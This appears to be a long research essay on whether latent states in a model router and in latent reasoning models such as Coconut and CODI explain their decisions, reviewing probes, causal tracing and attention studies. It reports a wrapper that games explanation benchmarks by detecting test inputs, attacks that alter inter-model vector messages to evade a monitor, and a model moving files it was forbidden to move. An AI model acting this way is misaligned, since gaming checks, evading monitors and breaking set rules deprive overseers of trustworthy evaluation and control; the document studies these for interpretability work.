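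Causes that work only in combination raise the opposite problem. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposed method for choosing them. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the paired factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either one of the pair would lower the score by 4. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Whether the notice lists the right reasons depends on whether it is meant to divide responsibility among the factors or to help the applicant.

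### Exact accounts and simple summaries

The full list of a router's weights, with instructions for multiplying them, describes its calculation exactly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" of a network and describes it as accurate, complete and falsifiable. But it's far too long to be illuminating. A user who wants to know why the receipt went to model A wouldn't find out by reading millions of numbers.

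At the other extreme, suppose the rule "large files go to A, small files go to B" matches the toy router on 950 of 1,000 queries. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view, the rule could be faithful enough to be useful. But if the router sends 94% of all queries to A, the rule "everything goes to A" does almost as well. And if the 50 exceptions are all receipts in Arabic, the original rule is useless to an auditor who wants to know whether the router treats languages equally.

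A rule can also match the outputs for the wrong reason. "Documents go to A" might also reach 95%, because most large files are documents. That rule would be highly behaviourally faithful but wrong about what the router responds to.

### Tests that create unnatural inputs

An experimenter who removes the text from a receipt has to put something in its place, perhaps black bars. The router's training data may not have included such receipts, so its estimate could fall because of the bars rather than the missing text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to such inputs partly reflects its random starting weights and its general tendency towards certain answers. They propose a change to training to reduce the problem.

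Another approach is to remove the supposedly important features from the training data and train the model again. As *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) explains, this no longer tests the model people are using. And if the new model does just as well, the explanation may have been wrong, or other features may have carried the same information.

Unnatural inputs also make the tests easy to cheat. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that changes a model's output when it detects that a test has cut words out of the input. On one dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

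Mayne and colleagues avoid deletion by comparing real cases that differ in at most two features. An experimenter could test a router the same way, using ordinary photographs of receipts that vary in size and print density. Finding close matches takes more data, but the router would be responding to the kind of input it normally handles.

### Three conditions

An explanation of a routing decision must first be understandable to the person who needs it. An engineer might use a chart of internal activity that a customer couldn't understand, but a bare list of weights would help neither.

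A faithful explanation must also be true of the computation, meaning that the inputs or internal states it cites had the influence it claims, over the range of queries it claims to cover. The "dense text" rationale fails this condition, even if it sounds sensible.

Finally, an explanation must be open to a test that could refute it, a requirement Šekrst and Geld call independence. "Model A was the best fit for this query" is easy to understand, but it would suit any choice the router made, with only the name changed. "With a smaller file, the router would have chosen model B" might prove false, and a user can test it by uploading a smaller file.

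## Why a useful state is not yet an explanation

LatentRouter chooses models better with its capsules than without them. It is tempting to conclude that the capsules must contain the reasons for its choices, and that we only need to read them off. The argument against this conclusion has four premises:

1. Training rewards the capsules only for helping the router forecast which model will answer well.
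2. Many different sets of capsules lead to exactly the same forecasts and choices.
3. An explanation must make a claim that its audience can understand and check.
4. Nothing in the training supplies such a claim.

If all four are true, better routing is not evidence that a capsule explains a decision. Suppose two routers give every model the same score on every query, but the first number in a capsule rises with the amount of print in one router and depends on both print and brightness in the other. Both routers will do equally well on any benchmark, so benchmark results can't be used to decide what the number means.

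LatentRouter's results show that it responds to some differences between queries. The argument is about whether we can infer from this what a capsule means. Its least obvious premise is that different capsules can give identical results, which follows from LatentRouter's equations under two assumptions.

### Different capsules, identical scores

The simplest change is to relabel the capsules. If someone swaps the reference vectors that produce the third and fifth capsules, those two capsules trade places on every query. The router updates each capsule separately, with the same learned weights for all seven, so the two remain swapped after each round. Each model token takes a weighted average of the capsules, and the weights it gives those two also trade places, so the average stays the same. There are 5,040 ways to order seven capsules, and all of them give the same scores.

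Relabelling only moves a capsule's contents to another position. Another change alters the numbers inside the capsules. Let M be an invertible linear map, which is a table of numbers that converts each vector into another one, and for which a second table, M⁻¹, converts it back. Replace every capsule rₖ with Mrₖ, and replace U, the table with which the model tokens read the capsules, with UM⁻¹. Then

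(UM⁻¹)(Mrₖ) = Urₖ

The attention weights therefore stay the same. Every other layer that reads the capsules needs the same change: the table that converts them before averaging, the layer that reads them in the feedback step, and the first layer of the correction. The steps that write capsules must also multiply their results by M to put them in the new code. Each capsule in each round is then M times its original value, while every model token, forecast and score is unchanged.

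In a small example with invented figures, each capsule holds two numbers. One layer multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results. M replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference.

| | Original router | Altered router |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule for the receipt | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Capsule for a beach photograph | (0, 3) | (3, −3) |
| Weights of the reading layer | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
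| Result for the receipt | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Result for the beach photograph | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the original router, the first number might measure print, since it is 2 for the receipt and 0 for the beach. In the altered router, it is 3 for both. An engineer who read it as "amount of print" would be right about the original router and wrong about the altered one, and could not tell the two apart by testing the routers' choices.

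The proof assumes that the correction pools the capsules symmetrically, for example by averaging them, and that no step normalises their coordinates. Cheng and Dong's equations do not specify either. If the router instead joins the seven capsules end to end, rearranging the next layer's weights undoes the relabelling. If it keeps only the largest value of each coordinate, relabelling still works but most linear maps do not. Even then, only the bounded correction can change, by at most 2ρ for each model, and the quality forecasts remain identical.

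Normalisation restricts the choice of M more. A common kind subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their spread. If M stretched one coordinate, no fixed table in the next layer could undo it. Many rotations still work if the next layer can absorb the normalisation's learned scaling factors. Reordering the coordinates inside every capsule works either way.

The loss is the same for all of these equivalent routers, because its five parts depend only on forecasts, scores and corrections. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, but this wouldn't distinguish rotated versions either, since rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. Training might still reach some codes more often than others. Researchers would have to examine the capsules to find out, because they couldn't tell from the routing scores.

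M acts on each capsule separately, so any information the third capsule held about print is still there. The proof therefore doesn't rule out claims about what a whole capsule contains, though such claims need separate evidence. That evidence applies only to the router it came from, because a second training run might distribute the information differently.

Training may produce meaningful capsules because meaningful features are useful. For example, the amount of print in a picture probably affects which model answers best, so a router that forecasts well may represent it. But the claim that a capsule represents print is still a person's hypothesis, and it needs a test. A router could instead respond to the white backgrounds that often accompany print and forecast almost as well. Training wouldn't correct this mistake, because none of the losses compares a capsule with a description of the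 picture.

### Causes and accounts of causes

A more serious objection is that the capsule helped produce the decision, so it must be more faithful than any sentence written afterwards, which the writer may have made up.

In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip is part of the cause. The statement "The heating came on because the room fell below 18 degrees" is an account of the cause, and it could be false, for instance if someone had pressed the override button. The bent strip is neither true nor false. Faithfulness is a property of reports, and a capsule is part of the calculation rather than a report about it. A correct explanation may need to mention the capsule because of its role in the calculation.

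An explanation of the router's choice may not need to mention the capsules at all. In the earlier worked example, the router would have made the same choice with blank capsules at most cost settings. At those settings, someone who presented the capsules as the explanation would have been pointing to something that did not affect the choice.

The objection is right that access to the internal state matters. Someone who can change a capsule and rerun the router can find out whether an explanation is wrong, which isn't possible with only the picture and the name of the chosen model. The capsules are therefore valuable evidence for an explanation, just as the strip's position is evidence about the thermostat.

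### Routing weights as reasons

Attention weights seem to offer a shortcut to an explanation, because they show where a network draws its information from. Developers often display them as highlights on a text, implying that the brightest words were the reasons for the output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of networks that read a text in both directions before applying attention. They argued that if so, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

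Attention weights did not consistently match the effect of removing words, and changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the agreement between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. One network judged a review negative with most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found that very different weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006.

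Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause was the vectors to which the weights are applied. By the time the network applies attention, the vector for "waste" may contain information from every other word in the review, so a large weight on the vector is not necessarily a large weight on the word. Results from simpler networks that handled each word separately supported this. On film reviews, the agreement between attention and a measure of how sensitive the output was to each word was about 0.65 for these networks and 0.37 for the more complex ones. Attention also behaved as expected when a network detected diabetes in hospital notes, which they think is because a few words in those notes are decisive.

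Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that calculates them and picked new ones for each text separately, so no trained model had produced the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

They proposed stricter tests. In one, they set all the attention weights equal and retrained the model. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could explain almost none of the model's performance. In another, they trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. On film reviews, one of these models matched the original's accuracy although its weights differed by 0.405 (the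 maximum possible difference is about 0.69). This result supports Jain and Wallace, although the alternative weights were less extreme than theirs.

In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the attention weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. For diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The weights from ordinary training therefore held reusable information about which words matter, and the substitutes held much less. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they warn against treating it as the "one true, faithful interpretation".

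The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In the first review, the network put most of its weight on "waste", and this is true whatever result other weights would have produced. But the weights alone don't establish that the network classified the review as negative because of "waste".

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes one source of ambiguity in attention weights. Two sets of weights, A₁ and A₂, can produce the same average from the same token vectors T (A₁T = A₂T). The method removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the average, which leaves the same weights in both cases. For example, if two tokens have identical vectors and weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the method gives each a weight of 0.3. This makes the weights unique, but it doesn't show what the vectors contain.

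### What LatentRouter's weights could show

The weights that LatentRouter's model tokens use to read the capsules have some advantages over the capsules' own numbers. The linear map M doesn't change these weights. They are also probably unique in the sense just described, because seven long vectors rarely cancel out unless two capsules hold nearly the same information.

Even so, capsule weights don't explain a decision well. A weight of 0.6 on the third capsule doesn't point to a particular word or part of a picture, because each capsule can mix information from the whole query and, after the first round, from the models. Jain and Wallace blamed this kind of mixing for attention's failure to explain predictions in their networks, and LatentRouter does more mixing than those networks did.

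The weights don't show whether a capsule counts for or against a model, either. Model A's token might put a large weight on a capsule that registers print because A reads print well, or because A fails on it. The weights also don't measure how much a capsule contributes. If the fifth capsule's vector is five times as long as the third's, a weight of 0.2 on the fifth adds more than a weight of 0.6 on the third.

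Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would transfer easily to LatentRouter. An experimenter could fix every weight at one seventh and retrain. The router could still match queries to models, because a later step multiplies the average capsule by each model's token. Comparing its score with the original router's would show how much the learned weights add. The experimenter could also shuffle the weights and count how many choices change, or match up the capsules from the three training runs and compare their weights. Cheng and Dong report none of these tests. Their ablation of latent communication removes the whole exchange between capsules and model tokens, so it can't isolate the effect of the weights.

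### The precedent of capsule networks

Researchers expected the routing in capsule networks, image classifiers whose capsules represent objects and their parts, to be readable. Sabour and colleagues designed it to assign parts to wholes, so they had much better grounds for that expectation than anyone has with LatentRouter. They expected the routing to carve a parse tree, a diagram of which part belongs to which object, out of the network "like a sculpture is carved from a rock".

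In such a network, the length of a capsule's vector is meant to give the probability that a part is present, and its direction describes features such as position and angle. Each lower capsule predicts each higher capsule's vector. A nose capsule, for example, predicts where the face should be. The network compares these predictions with the higher capsule's actual vector and strengthens the links where they agree. After a few repetitions, the nose and mouth should both have strong links to the face.

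Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, argued that the links form a built-in "relevance path", so a decision can be traced back through the network without a separate method. In experiments on handwritten digits, they varied the numbers in the final capsules and watched the reconstructed digits change in thickness and shape, and they examined digits that the network had misclassified. Neither experiment tests whether the links match part-whole relationships.

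Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, using 121 network designs. They trained some on handwritten digits and others on small colour photographs. If the links form a parse tree, they should change with the image. In a network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, a capsule in the second or third layer effectively had fewer than two possible destinations, so its route was almost the same for every image. Vector lengths should also stay the same when a digit is shifted or rotated, but they changed more as the shift or rotation grew.

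On average, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead, meaning that they stayed close to zero for every image, and in other networks the figure reached 84%. That left about six live capsules to distinguish ten digits, too few for each digit to have its own. Yet these networks, which Mitterreiter and colleagues trained, classified 99.2% of ordinary digits correctly, and networks with fixed, equal links were more accurate still. The networks therefore classified digits well without the structure that was supposed to explain how they did it.

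In *REM*, Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) measured how orderly the links were. They rounded the link strengths to a few levels, recorded the pattern for each image, and calculated the entropy of the patterns, which is higher when the patterns are more varied. After one pass through the training data, accuracy was 97.53% and entropy 1.83. By the 190th pass, accuracy had risen to 99.55% and entropy to 9.41. The more accurate network had 8,147 distinct patterns for 10,000 test images, far too many to use as a catalogue of parts.

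This is compatible with the nearly static routes that Mitterreiter and colleagues found, because those were in the middle layers of deeper networks, while Renzulli and colleagues recorded the links from a large layer of capsules straight to the final ones. Each of these recorded patterns contains so many links that small differences between images are enough to produce a new one.

Renzulli and colleagues then removed about 86% of the network's weights during training. Entropy fell from 9.53 to 4.16 with no loss of accuracy, and the number of patterns for images classified as a 2 dropped from 1,007 to 15. Images with the same pattern often shared a visible feature, such as the angle of a stroke. Two equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in how orderly their routing is. But entropy hardly fell when the network included its usual decoder, which reconstructs the image, and on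 a harder set of photographs the pruned network was less accurate than the unpruned one (54.0% versus 58.5%).

Other researchers have also moved away from the original expectation. *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023) examined networks trained on digits, photographs and faces, and found the part-whole structure weaker than people commonly claim. *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (Gu, 2021) obtained explanations of individual classifications by replacing the routing with a form of attention. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), Hinton, one of the inventors of capsules, identified a "fundamental weakness" in them. They force a hard decision about whether two similar parts, such as a car headlight and an eye, are the same kind of thing. If one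 capsule represents both, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if each has its own capsule, the network can't capture what they have in common.

### Reading a state with an instrument

More recent work has had better results by using routing for a simpler purpose. In *Interpreting Capsule Networks for Image Classification by Routing Path Visualization*, Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues (2026) map how much of each region of an image the network routes to each capsule. The maps precisely located the object that the network had classified, even though the training data included no locations. They show only which regions contributed to a capsule and don't require a tree of parts. Bhullar and colleagues say only that this helps people "speculate how the network makes a prediction".

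A map that highlights the cat when the network answers "cat" is plausible, but people would expect that result even from an unfaithful map, so a less expected result is more informative. *Showing AI's Work* (Safdari, 2026) reports that the method revealed that a brain tumour classifier sometimes relied on the outline of the skull or the position of the scan slice. The researchers suspect that certain tumour types often appeared at certain positions in the training images.

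This case supports the view that an internal state can explain a decision to an engineer with the right tool. But the routing values would have meant little by themselves. Researchers needed a method for projecting them onto the image, and someone who knew that a skull outline should not determine the type of tumour, before they could claim that the classifier partly uses the skull. That claim could be wrong, and researchers can test it by masking the outline and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

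The same would apply to LatentRouter. Suppose an engineer built such a map and it showed that the third capsule draws mainly on the receipt's white margins. The engineer could then predict that cropping the margins would lower the forecast for model A. If the forecast did not change, the explanation would be wrong, however clear the map looked.

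## Information that can be read and information that is used

To find out whether LatentRouter's third capsule contains information about print, an engineer could train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a latent state. The engineer would record the capsule for a few thousand pictures, label each picture "print" or "no print", and fit the probe to most of them. If the probe labels the remaining pictures correctly, information about print is decodable from the capsule. A probe can't show that the router causally uses that information, which is true only if changing the information inside the capsule changes the router's output.

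### A probe that finds unused information

Suppose a toy router's latent state consists of two numbers. The next layer subtracts the second number from the first, and the router picks model A if the result is positive.

| Picture | Latent state | Difference | Choice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright receipt | (4, 3) | 1 | A | 7 |
| Dark receipt | (2, 1) | 1 | A | 3 |
| Bright chart | (3, 4) | −1 | B | 7 |
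| Dark chart | (1, 2) | −1 | B | 3 |

A probe that adds the two numbers and outputs "bright" when the sum is above 5 classifies all four pictures correctly, but brightness has no effect on the router's choice. Adding 2 to both numbers for the dark receipt gives (4, 3), which changes the probe's output to "bright". The difference is still 1, so the router still picks A.

An experimenter who only deleted parts of the state could miss this. Setting the first number to zero for the dark receipt gives a difference of −1 and sends the receipt to B, so the state matters. The probe shows that the state contains brightness. But the router uses the difference between the numbers, and brightness is in their sum, so these two findings together don't show that brightness matters.

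A powerful probe can also mislead by memorising the training examples. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In the router's case, an experimenter could flip a coin for each shop whose receipts appear in the data and train the same kind of probe to predict the result. The probe can succeed only by recognising each shop and memorising its coin flip. If it scores 90% on print and 55% on the coin flips, the capsule probably represents print in an accessible way. If it scores 90% and 88%, the print score is weak evidence about the capsule, because the probe could have reached it by memorising.

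### Causal tracing

Causal tracing tests whether a model uses an internal state. The experimenter runs the model on one input, then on a second input that leads to a different answer. The experimenter then repeats the second run, but copies in one internal state from the first. If the first answer comes back, the copied state carried information that can determine the answer.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measure the indirect effect of a state s as

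IE(s) = 1 − D(normal ‖ patched) / D(normal ‖ different)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities in two runs, and "patched" is the run with the copied state. A value of 1 means the copy fully restored the original answer probabilities, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative value means the copy moved the probabilities further from the original.

Suppose the model gives the answer 70 a probability of 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 on the different input and 0.7 in the patched run, with the rest going to a single wrong answer. The divergence from the normal run is 0.12 for the patched run and 1.76 for the different input, so the indirect effect is about 0.93.

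### Models that reason without words

Cheng and Dong report no such test of their capsules, but several groups have tested latent reasoning models. A language model usually reasons by writing a chain of thought, in which each token becomes part of the input for the next. A latent reasoning model instead uses the vector from which it would normally choose a token as its next input. These vectors, or latent thoughts, have no labels, much like routing capsules.

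Coconut and CODI are the two models that researchers have studied most. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how both are trained. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces one written step at a time with a latent thought until no written steps remain. CODI learns alongside a model that writes out its reasoning, and training makes a key vector in CODI more like the corresponding vector in that model. Both therefore learn from written solutions, unlike routing capsules.

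Coconut and CODI both showed signs of readable reasoning. Hao and colleagues thought Coconut followed several lines of reasoning at once and gradually dropped the bad ones, like a breadth-first search. Shen and colleagues found intermediate results of calculations in CODI's latent thoughts, as if the model were using them as a scratchpad.

### The same patterns in the controls

Aswal and colleagues checked whether these patterns come from latent reasoning. They trained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small on two tasks, school arithmetic and a graph task. In the graph task, the model follows chains of statements of the form "every X is a Y" to decide which category something belongs to.

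They compared the results with four controls. Pause-as-thought follows Coconut's training schedule but uses fixed learned tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it feeds nothing back. Perturbed Coconut keeps the feedback but mixes up the stages of the schedule. The third control writes out its reasoning, and the fourth is GPT-2 without training on the tasks.

Aswal and colleagues tested for search by measuring, after each latent thought, how much probability the model gave to the categories it could reach. In Coconut, the probability of categories on the way to the right answer rose and became more concentrated, as expected if the model were searching. However, Pause-as-thought showed the same pattern without any feedback, and Perturbed Coconut, which has feedback, showed the reverse. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that the feedback carries out a search, and it seems to depend more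 on the training schedule.

Aswal and colleagues looked for a scratchpad with the logit lens, which passes a latent thought through the layer that normally chooses the next token and lists the most likely tokens. Pause-as-thought produced correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI did. CODI's thoughts alternated between results and other content, but so did those of Coconut and of the model that had only learned to write its reasoning. When they repeated the experiment with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, CODI's thoughts no longer alternated.

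### Accuracy without the latent thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts from the trained GPT-2 models and measured their accuracy (in %).

| | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
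| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |

Coconut does not need its latent thoughts for the graph task, where it seemed to search, but it depends heavily on them for arithmetic. Latent thoughts can even hurt performance, since Perturbed Coconut did better at arithmetic without them.

A model might still use its latent thoughts when it has them and another method when it doesn't. Causal tracing tests for this. On the graph task, copying in the latent thoughts from the normal run restored none of the original answer, while copying in the vectors for the question restored most of it. On arithmetic, copying all the latent thoughts together had the largest effect in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, while copying single thoughts had small effects.

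The two tests give conflicting results for the Llama version of Coconut. Removing its thoughts cut its arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but copying them in restored almost nothing. One possible reason is that by the end of training the model always answered after a series of latent thoughts, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format of answering without them rather than from lost information.

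### Influence in a few directions

A latent thought in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and not every change to them affects the answer equally. Aswal and colleagues calculated which small changes would most affect the model's error across many problems, and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. They then split each thought h into a part h_B along these directions and a remainder, and rescaled only h_B:

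new thought = (h − h_B) + αh_B

Setting α to 0 deletes the sensitive part, and values above 1 amplify it. Coconut had about 12 sensitive directions on the graph task and 127 on arithmetic, and CODI had 33 and 36. Deleting them lowered arithmetic accuracy, but deleting the same number of random directions did not. This is good evidence that the influence is concentrated, although 127 of 768 is not a very small share.

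On the graph task, deleting the sensitive directions changed nothing, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that "used" and "ignored" are too crude as categories. The amplification result supports this less strongly than the deletion result does, because some of the effects appeared only when the researchers multiplied part of a thought by a large factor (they tested values up to 100). A state that can change an answer when amplified that much may contribute almost nothing at its normal strength.

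The method also doesn't identify what a direction represents. An engineer would learn that it affects the answer, but not whether it represents a subtotal or the number of crossword puzzles in the question.

### Decoding whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe are more optimistic. They also found that Coconut and CODI rarely need latent thoughts to solve logic puzzles, so they looked for readable reasoning only in arithmetic, where the thoughts matter.

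One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems asks how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution calculates 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they converted Coconut's latent thoughts into tokens, the most likely token was 30 at one thought, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. Their search program works backwards from the final answer. It counts a solution as found if each step's result is among the ten most likely tokens at some thought and the numbers used to calculate it are available earlier.

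For correctly answered problems, the program found a reference solution in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. It found solutions to other problems with the same number of steps in at most 8% of cases, so the search does not find just any solution of the same length. When the models answered wrongly, it found a reference solution in 24% to 36% of cases.

These figures allow numbers to come from the question itself. Without that allowance, the rate falls to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. Those models' latent thoughts mostly contain the intermediate results, such as 30 and 40, and the program fills in the rest of the calculation.

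Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that does not need a reference solution. They propose a calculation that a latent thought might represent, change a number in the question, and check whether the thought changes as the calculation predicts. If there are 4 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the 30 should become 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. This is stronger evidence than a plain readout because it shows that the latent thought responds to changes in the question as predicted. But the method changes the question and not the latent thought, so it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models causally use the decoded solutions.

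In another experiment, they trained models on identical data to answer immediately, after latent thoughts, or after written reasoning. On arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy when it answered immediately was within one percentage point of its accuracy when it used latent thoughts. A model can therefore depend on its latent thoughts when it uses them, even though it could do almost as well without them.

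### Editing latent thoughts

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, intervened on the latent thoughts of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers. Rotating one early thought towards a direction associated with the answer changed 21.5%, and moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%.

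Chang and colleagues then used several edits of this kind to improve the models without retraining them. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in every combination they tested. They take this to confirm that latent thoughts are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process".

The edits show that latent thoughts can steer an answer, but they are weaker evidence of what the thoughts do when nobody edits them. An edit toward the correct answer may add information that wasn't there before, which could explain why it changed more answers than removing the thoughts did. The main comparison also lacks matched models without latent reasoning, so it can't show whether the same edits would work as well on ordinary internal states.

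Chang and colleagues also moved a whole sequence of latent thoughts from one problem to another. This changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they moved a written chain of thought. They emphasise the direction of the effect, since the latent thoughts shifted answers towards those of the donor problem more consistently (48.3% against 30.0%). Even so, if the latent thoughts contained most of the plan for solving a problem, one would expect moving them to change far more than 2.5% of answers.

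### Where the studies disagree

Some of the apparent conflict comes from different controls. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared each solution with solutions to other problems, which tests whether the decoded numbers belong to that problem. Aswal and colleagues compared latent reasoning models with other models, which tests whether the numbers appear because of latent reasoning. Both can be right, because a model may have learned from written solutions to calculate 30 and 40, and these numbers may then appear in its internal states whether or not it feeds latent thoughts back.

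They also used different standards for order. Aswal and colleagues checked whether each thought contains the result of the step with the same number, and found that such matches became rare at later steps in every model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe required only that a number appear before any result that depends on it, so a model can pass their test while failing the stricter one.

The studies disagree about how much a readable pattern shows. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded steps for solving simple arithmetic and think the models probably use them. Aswal and colleagues reject such inferences without matched controls and an intervention. Their argument is stronger on this point because their own controls reproduced the pattern. But that doesn't show that the decoded steps are unused, and the latent thoughts as a whole clearly matter in arithmetic.

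Estimates of how much models rely on latent thoughts also differ. Aswal and colleagues' Coconut lost 28 percentage points of accuracy in arithmetic, so at least 28% of its answers must have changed, far more than the 10.7% that changed in Chang and colleagues' study. The models differ in size and training, which may explain the gap.

The optimistic results are less encouraging for routing capsules than they look. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their success may be a by-product of training on written solutions. A capsule has no equivalent of the 30 and 40 in a reference solution, and LatentRouter has no output layer that turns capsules into words.

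### What a stronger reader adds

Information may still be present when a simple probe fails to find it. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Calibrated Latent Reader, a small transformer that takes as input the latent thoughts and each candidate answer, but not the original problem. The table shows how often different readers identified, from four candidates, the answer that the GPT-2 version of CODI would give.

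| Reader | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Candidates only, latent state set to zero | 35.9% |
| Linear probe | 53.4% |
| Best other probe | 65.4% |
| Calibrated Latent Reader | 76.1% |

The row with the blank state is a control that shows how much a reader can guess from the candidates alone. CODI solved only 42% of the test problems, so the answers the readers had to identify were often wrong. A monitor could use such a reader to anticipate a mistake.

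The difference was even greater when the question was whether a given number appears in the reference solution. The linear probe scored 50.1%, no better than chance, while the Calibrated Latent Reader scored 76.2%. An engineer who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that CODI's states did not contain this information.

A better reader still doesn't explain the answer because, as Wang and colleagues point out, finding information in a state does not establish that the model uses it. One of their experiments suggests that readers learn to recognise difficult problems more than successful reasoning. The readers accurately predicted which problems CODI would solve. But when Wang and colleagues ran the same problem several times with small random changes to the latent thoughts, the readers' scores barely correlated with the chance of success (about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match).

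Information can also affect a model without a reader detecting it. Wang and colleagues tested a reader on messages that one model passes to another as vectors. The reader first compresses each message, so it cannot detect any change that the compression removes. In simulated attacks, changing a message by only 1% made the receiving model give a chosen wrong answer without setting off the alarm in about 70% of cases. The reverse happened with the toy router, where the probe detected a change that had no effect on the router.

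### Readouts that go out of date

A reader that works well in ordinary cases can fail when circumstances change. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave language models a set of files to move and a rule against moving locked ones. Background events indicated that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the models had to work this out from the history.

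Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model whether each file was locked and compared the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked". They scored this readout by AUROC, the chance that a locked file gets a higher score than an unlocked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when a file's lock state had not changed since the history last stated it, but 0.28 when it had changed to the opposite state, so the model tended to report the old state. Linear probes of its internal states also did worse after a change, scoring 0.47 to 0.69 instead of 0.83 to 0.97.

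Even an accurate readout did not explain what the model did. When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 106 of its 112 forbidden moves of log files involved files that the history correctly described as locked, and in such cases its answers about locks were almost always right. Copying internal states between runs gave a possible reason. The answer about the lock depended mainly on the vectors for the question's words, while the command to move the file depended more on the earlier history. Mouseli and Moayedi had in effect been reading a different calculation from the one that produced the command.

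An engineer could make the same mistake with a router. Suppose a probe extracts from the model tokens LatentRouter's estimate of how well model A handles print, and the provider then replaces A with a worse version. The probe's output may still be correct for the old version, but anyone who takes it as a description of the current one will be wrong. A test of the probe should therefore include cases where something has changed.

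### A swap test for routing capsules

The following experiment is a proposal, not a reported result. An experimenter would run a query about a document, such as the receipt, and a query about a chart for which the router prefers a different model, and save the capsules from both. They would then rerun the receipt query with its third capsule replaced by the chart query's third capsule, and record whether the chosen model changes. They would repeat this for each of the seven capsules, in both directions, over many pairs of queries.

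LatentRouter takes about 0.06 milliseconds to make a decision. Testing all seven capsules in both directions on 100,000 pairs would require 1.4 million decisions, or about a minute and a half of computing.

The experimenter should make the swap before the first round of updates, because later capsules also contain information about the models. Everything else must stay as recorded in the receipt, including the estimates from past queries, the forecast costs and the list of available models. Otherwise the chart's record of similar queries could favour model B, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the effect to the capsule. Setting the cost weight λ to zero at first would keep price from affecting the comparison.

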